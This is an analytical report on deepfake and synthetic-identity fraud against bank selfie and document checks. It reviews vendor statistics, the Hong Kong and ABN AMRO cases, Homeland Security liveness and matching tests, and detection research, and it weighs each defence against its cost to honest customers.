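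TransUnion's 3.8% rate was the lowest since its series began in 2022. The company itself suggested that clients might have set their systems to let more medium-risk transactions through, which would lower the rate even if criminals' behavior hadn't changed.

All five companies sell protection against the crimes they count, so they benefit from alarming numbers. But their data are still useful. SentiLink analyzed 236 million applications in half a year, far more than any academic study of these attacks could collect. Vendors also see new methods early, whereas prosecutors publicly described OnlyFake's output about two years after the site went offline.

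The findings about how attacks work may be the most useful, because they depend less on the total. Entrust found that a significant share of injected media was genuine footage or documents, stolen and replayed. Software that looks only for signs of AI would miss this material. Consistent with this, Smile ID found that signals from its phone software, rather than image analysis alone, triggered nearly 90% of its fraud blocks.

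The companies' findings are somewhat more credible where they agree. Entrust and TransUnion both report falling overall fraud rates, which doesn't obviously help them sell their products. Entrust, TransUnion and Smile ID all describe a shift toward attacks on existing accounts. Entrust attributes 52% of bank fraud to account takeover, and Smile ID saw more than five times as many fraud attempts at authentication as at account opening. Still, vendors can share a bias, and companies that sell continuing checks benefit when customers believe that one check at the start isn't enough.

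### What synthetic identities cost

Estimates of financial loss are scarcer. TransUnion put US lenders' exposure to synthetic identities at $2.6 billion at the end of 2025, down from $3.1 billion a year earlier. This exposure is a potential loss, and it counts only the credit available to suspected synthetic identities through car loans, bank cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans. TransUnion calculates it by applying a proprietary formula to credit records covering about 400 million consumers. Financial IT's *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data* (2025) reports an earlier TransUnion figure of more than $3.3 billion for the end of 2024, so revisions can be a substantial fraction of a year's change.

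The research firm Datos Insights estimates actual losses, but only on unsecured US credit. Mitek's *The business impact of synthetic identity fraud* gives its figures as $1.80 billion in 2020, $2.94 billion in 2025 and a projected $3.12 billion in 2026. Mitek, which sells identity verification, describes the growth as roughly 16% a year, and CFO Dive repeated that rate. The rate is wrong. The 2020 and 2025 figures imply growth of about 10% a year, and 16% would have brought losses to almost $3.8 billion by 2025. The projected rise for 2026 is only 6%, which is odd because the study expects AI to speed up the growth.

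The Datos study draws on interviews and a 2025 survey of 114 fraud executives in several world regions, according to nocash.ro. That seems a thin basis for estimating US losses to the nearest $10 million. Mitek concedes that lenders often misclassify this fraud as other losses.

The Miami Herald's *Equifax flagged how synthetic identify fraud is slipping past every lender* cites much larger "industry estimates" of $20 billion to $40 billion a year. These may cover more than consumer credit, but without a stated method there is little reason to prefer them to the better-supported range of a few billion dollars a year for US consumer lending.

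Neither TransUnion nor Datos separates out the part of its figures due to AI. TransUnion's exposure figure fell by about 16% in 2025, but it would probably have risen if generative AI had already caused a surge in synthetic borrowers. TransUnion suggests that criminals may be moving to less-prepared sectors, such as education and telecommunications. Losses from long-cultivated identities could also take years to appear.

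### Gartner's forecast for 2026

In February 2024 the research firm Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2026 deepfake attacks on face biometrics would lead 30% of enterprises to stop considering face-based verification and authentication "reliable in isolation".

With 2026 nearly over, there appears to be no published survey of companies on that question. The closest ones cover preparedness. *Deepfakes are overwhelming businesses unprepared to deal with AI threat* (McConvey, 2026) reports that 93% of leaders surveyed by Pindrop, which sells deepfake detection, feared they were unprepared. In June 2026, 53% of business leaders told TransUnion that synthetic identity fraud was the threat they were least prepared to manage. A company can feel unprepared and still trust its face check, so neither result shows whether the forecast was right.

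Gartner's forecast may well be true, because the words "in isolation" make it easy to fulfill. Banks already combine the selfie with a document and a search of records, so many of them might have agreed with the statement in 2024. A proper test would have surveyed the same companies in 2024 and again in the forecast year, and asked those that had lost trust whether deepfakes were the reason.

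## Swapped faces in selfie checks: cases, tests and defences

Fourteen months after Gartner's forecast, Hong Kong police arrested eight people who had allegedly got past local banks' selfie checks with other people's identity cards. According to the South China Morning Post's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring, opening bank accounts* (2025), the group used at least 21 cards whose owners had reported them lost. It applied for 44 bank accounts and opened 30. Police said the group used the accounts to take out loans and make card purchases worth HK$860,000 (about US$110,000), and to launder more than HK$1.2 million.

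In about half of the 30 successful applications, the group used AI to merge a fraudster's face with the cardholder's portrait on the card. In the rest, it replaced the portrait with an unblended photo of the fraudster. The fraudster then submitted his own selfie.

Thirty out of 44 is a success rate of 68%. Such a rate can't be calculated from vendors' counts of detected attacks. It probably overstates how well the method works in general, since police are more likely to notice a group that has opened many accounts.

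Hong Kong has had several similar cases. TVB News' *Criminal syndicate forge ID cards with AI to open bank accounts* (2025) reports 22 arrests in October 2025 over 23 applications, of which 19 succeeded. The South China Morning Post put the money laundered in that case at more than HK$190 million. The applications ran from September 2024 to April 2025, so the two cases may overlap. 陳's *犯罪集團用假身份證頭像開戶洗黑錢 警拘15人* (2026) reports that police arrested another 15 people in September 2026 over forged card portraits and counted 210 suspicious applications to three banks and a payment company.

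A group arrested in 2023 swapped faces during the facial recognition step itself and succeeded only once, The Standard reported in *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program*. The later groups altered the card instead, which seems to have worked much better.

### The ABN AMRO accounts

The best-documented European case concerns ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank that lets people open an account with a photographed document and a selfie. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* covered the hearing in March 2026. Prosecutors told the Amsterdam district court that the defendant had submitted doctored images of his own face together with other people's documents. Some came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat and sent a copy of their ID when asked.

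One application exposed the scheme because it combined a woman's document with a selfie showing a man's face. The bank then investigated and found the rest.

The defendant said he knew nothing about deepfakes. He told the court that he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that somebody else had taken over his computer remotely and generated the images. But several of the pictures and documents were on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts. iProov (2026), a company that sells face verification, adds that border police had found envelopes of debit cards and PINs in his car.

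The court ordered further investigation in March and, on June 17, 2026, sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. According to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026), he must also pay ABN AMRO more than €13,000. Prosecutors had asked for about half that in March. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) puts the number of accounts at 47, one more than in March, and reports that criminals used some of them for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank.

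Police arrested a second man on October 28 in what looks like the same case, according to Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank*. The article doesn't name the bank, but it mentions a co-suspect who was sentenced to two and a half years in June.

### Resemblance and entitlement

Both cases were impersonation. The names and numbers belonged to real people, so a search of records would have confirmed them. The fraudsters' faces didn't match the documents, so they changed one of the two pictures being compared.

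Face matching software computes a set of numbers for each face, which can be pictured as an arrow. Two faces are often scored by the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Identical arrows score 1, and unrelated faces score close to 0 because their arrows are roughly at right angles. If a blended face lies exactly halfway between the fraudster's and the victim's, it is 45 degrees from each and scores cos 45° ≈ 0.71 against both. With a threshold of 0.5 (an invented figure), the software would match the blend with either person, although their two real faces would score about 0 against each other. Real blends are less tidy, but the software isn't malfunctioning when it accepts one, because the blend does resemble both people.

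The bank wants to know whether the applicant is entitled to use the identity. A high match score is evidence of this only if the portrait shows the document's owner and the selfie shows the applicant. The Hong Kong group falsified the portrait, while the Amsterdam defendant falsified the selfie, and the two attacks call for different defences.

iProov describes the two cases as the same technique and recommends liveness detection, which it sells. For Amsterdam, this is plausible. Brightside's *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, from a company that sells security training, makes a similar argument: the bank tested whether two faces were consistent, but did little to test whether a live person was present. Both companies acknowledge that public reports don't establish how the man delivered his selfies, so it's unclear whether this was a presentation attack or an injection attack.

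The recommendation looks wrong for Hong Kong. If the fraudster submitted an ordinary selfie, as the police described, even a perfect liveness detector would have passed it. The bank needed to notice the altered card, or to compare the selfie with a portrait the fraudster couldn't change. Hong Kong's banks had no such portrait. "They have no way to verify all Hongkongers' faces," the technology specialist Francis Fong told Ma in *Hong Kong banks urged to use government platform to combat deepfake applications*. The experts Ma interviewed wanted banks to verify new customers through a government platform. Where the identity document has a signed chip, that would serve the same purpose.

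### Face matching in the Homeland Security test

The US Department of Homeland Security's 2025 tests covered selfies as well as documents. In the matching track, 16 systems compared selfies with the portraits on identity documents. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten met all of the department's minimum thresholds and five met its stricter goals. Three vendors' systems failed to match more than half of the genuine pairs. Some errors occurred before any comparison, when the software failed to find and crop the portrait on the card.

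The testers also tried impostors who were demographically similar to the document's owner. False matches became 11 times as frequent on the median system, and only seven of the 16 systems kept them to an acceptable level. At that ratio, a system that wrongly matched one in 10,000 ordinary impostors would match 11 in 10,000 similar ones. That is still a low rate, and the best systems did better. Shufti says its product made 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or two in 10,000.

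The impostors in these results resembled the victim but had unaltered faces, so the results don't measure the attacks in Hong Kong or Amsterdam. If sharing demographic traits raises the error rate elevenfold, an image made from the victim's own features should raise it far more. A better matcher might even score a good blend as a closer match to the victim.

### Liveness detection and 100,000 applicants

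The liveness track included 12 passive systems, which analyze the selfie without asking the person to do anything, and six active ones, which ask for some action. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only one passive system, Paravision's, met the threshold for APCER, the share of attacks passed as genuine. Among the active systems, two met the threshold and a third met the stricter goal. Paravision's product chief said the results showed that passive liveness is no longer the weaker option. His own product's result supports that claim, but the other 11 passive systems missed the threshold.

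The table applies the rates of three systems to 100,000 applicants, assuming for illustration that 500 of them are attackers and that each person gets one attempt.

| System | APCER | BPCER | Attacks passed (of 500) | Genuine people flagged (of 99,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | Below 0.5% | 8 or 9 | Up to 498 |
| Idemia Public Security (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% | 16 or 17 | 4,776 |
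| PAD-A 2 (active, anonymous) | 0% | About 6% | 0 | About 5,970 |

Paravision's system catches about 491 attackers and flags up to 498 genuine people, so a flag is roughly as likely to be wrong as right. Idemia's system flags about ten genuine people for every attacker it catches. The share of wrong flags is high mostly because attackers are rare. If there were only 50 attackers, Paravision's system would also flag up to ten genuine people for each one it caught.

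PAD-A 2 stopped every attack in the test but also raised the most false alarms. Its true APCER could still be slightly above zero, because the test included too few attacks to rule out rare failures.

The same arithmetic makes a single accuracy figure hard to interpret. *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox* (Liang, 2026) says that in October 2026 Ping An reported more than 96% accuracy for deepfake detection in a testing program run by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. A system that let all of the 100,000 applicants above through would be 99.5% accurate.

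Most services let people try again. If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries Paravision's system five times has an 8.2% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.983⁵), so about 41 of the 500 attackers would get in rather than 8 or 9. But retries also help honest customers. With Idemia's rates, one retry would cut the number of genuine people finally rejected from 4,776 to about 229, and many firms would accept the accompanying rise in attackers passed from about 16 to 32.

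However, attempts probably aren't independent. An APCER averages over different kinds of attack, and a method that gets through once may well get through again. The ABN AMRO defendant got through 47 times. A genuine customer whose face or phone the software handles badly may also fail every time. A bank can limit the damage from repeated successful attacks by looking for connections between applications, such as the same face under several names.

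### Why injected video is a separate problem

A good result in a liveness test is evidence about objects in front of a camera. Detectors can learn to spot the flatness of a printed photo, the glare and pixel pattern of a screen, and the edges and wrong texture of a mask. Injected video needn't contain any of these signs, because no fake object was in front of the camera.

One defence is to check the capture device instead of the picture. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues tested this in *Virtual camera detection* (2025) for identity checks that run in a web browser. An attacker can inject video into these checks through a virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as a camera. Real and virtual cameras tend to respond differently when the browser requests a change in their settings, and a model can be trained to detect the difference without analysing the face.

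The researchers, who work for the identity company Verigram, used 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. All three of their models achieved an AUC above 0.9. The AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This result is promising, but it may overstate how well the models detect attacks. Attacks made up 96% of the sessions on Linux computers and only about 4% of those on Android phones, so a model could get part of its score just by recognizing the type of device.

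### Motion sensors and random gestures

Rantahalvari and colleagues tested motion detectors that rely on the slight movements of a phone held for a selfie. The test used 35 staged attacks and 375 genuine recordings from 30 people. The detectors rejected every attack in which the phone lay on a table or in a mount, but did much worse when somebody held the phone or when the timing of the recording was slightly off. Overall, the detector that accepted the fewest attacks still accepted 32% of them, and it rejected 2.37% of genuine attempts.

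None of the staged attacks involved real injection, and only six used a stationary phone. The researchers propose adding the signal to other checks, which seems about right. It requires no effort from the customer, and a detector that misses a third of attacks can still be useful if it catches some that the face software misses.

Random gesture checks require more from the customer, who must make an unpredictable series of movements. A prerecorded video can't supply these, but a real-time face swap can, though it may distort the face. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the gestures help detect face swaps. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with another person's face swapped in by one of two programs. The researchers injected the swapped video and scored it with a deepfake detector that hadn't been trained on either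 program's output.

The detector's AUC was 0.878 when the volunteers held still and averaged 0.988 across the gestures. But facial expressions gave no clear improvement, and one kind of gesture made one program's swaps harder to detect than holding still did. The gestures also took longer to complete in the attacks, with a median difference of about one second, although the equipment caused some of that delay.

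The complete system had an APCER of 2.8% (two of 72 attacks) and a BPCER of 11.1% (four of 36 genuine sessions). Both rates are very uncertain because the samples are so small. Even if the sessions were independent, two failures in 72 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 10%. The researchers also excluded sessions that ran out of time and didn't count them, so the results could leave out genuine users who struggled. If the BPCER really were 11.1%, the system would flag about 11,000 of the 99,500 honest applicants in the earlier example.

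Amada and colleagues detect face swaps by measuring how much the face in each video frame differs from the document portrait and how much it changes between frames, since a swapped face's identity may drift slightly as it moves. When trained on one collection of deepfakes and tested on another, their detector scored 21.5 percentage points higher than an earlier method that compared frames only with each other. But the method relies on the portrait being genuine, which it was not in the Hong Kong case.

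### What the standards require

According to Rantahalvari and colleagues, CEN/TS 18099, the European specification on injection attacks, defines the attack methods and instruments and sets out how to evaluate a product against them. The evaluation includes genuine users, so a product can't do well by rejecting everyone. ETSI TS 119 461, which calls for these tests, applies to trust services, such as those that issue electronic signatures. A bank outside its scope can still ask a vendor for the test report.

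Under NIST's 7% limit for accepted impostor attacks, about 35 of the 500 attackers in the example could pass. That limit is much looser than the best results in the Homeland Security test. According to iProov, NIST's 2025 guidelines require injection detection at the higher assurance levels.

In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security expanded its testing to explicitly cover deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). The department doesn't appear to have published results yet. Their usefulness will depend a lot on how the testers deliver the fakes. If they play deepfakes on a screen in front of a phone, the results will be of little use for judging defences against injection.

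### What the checks cost honest customers

Every flagged customer needs another way to prove who they are, such as a review by an employee or a visit to a branch. An app-only bank has no branch, and a review takes time, so some people will give up. The effort a check requires from customers also varies a lot between products. Paravision's passive check ran in 2.3 seconds, while Idemia's active one took 23 seconds on average, though 93% of its users were satisfied. A person who can't turn their head or follow instructions on a screen may be unable to complete a gesture check.

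The errors may also be more common for some groups. In the Homeland Security matching test, a couple of vendors' systems failed to extract portraits from documents more often for some demographic groups, although most systems had low failure rates for everyone. The gesture study provides little evidence on this, because all six volunteers came from one broad ethnic group.

Stronger checks usually collect more data. Comparing selfies with government portraits would address the weakness that the Hong Kong group exploited, but it would involve the state in opening a private account. A bank that stored recordings of phone movement to catch injected video might also be storing a new biometric of its customers. Rantahalvari and colleagues found that about four seconds of movement could verify which participant was holding the phone, with an error rate of roughly 1%. They recorded everyone on the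 same phone in a single session, so the movement would probably identify people less reliably in ordinary use.
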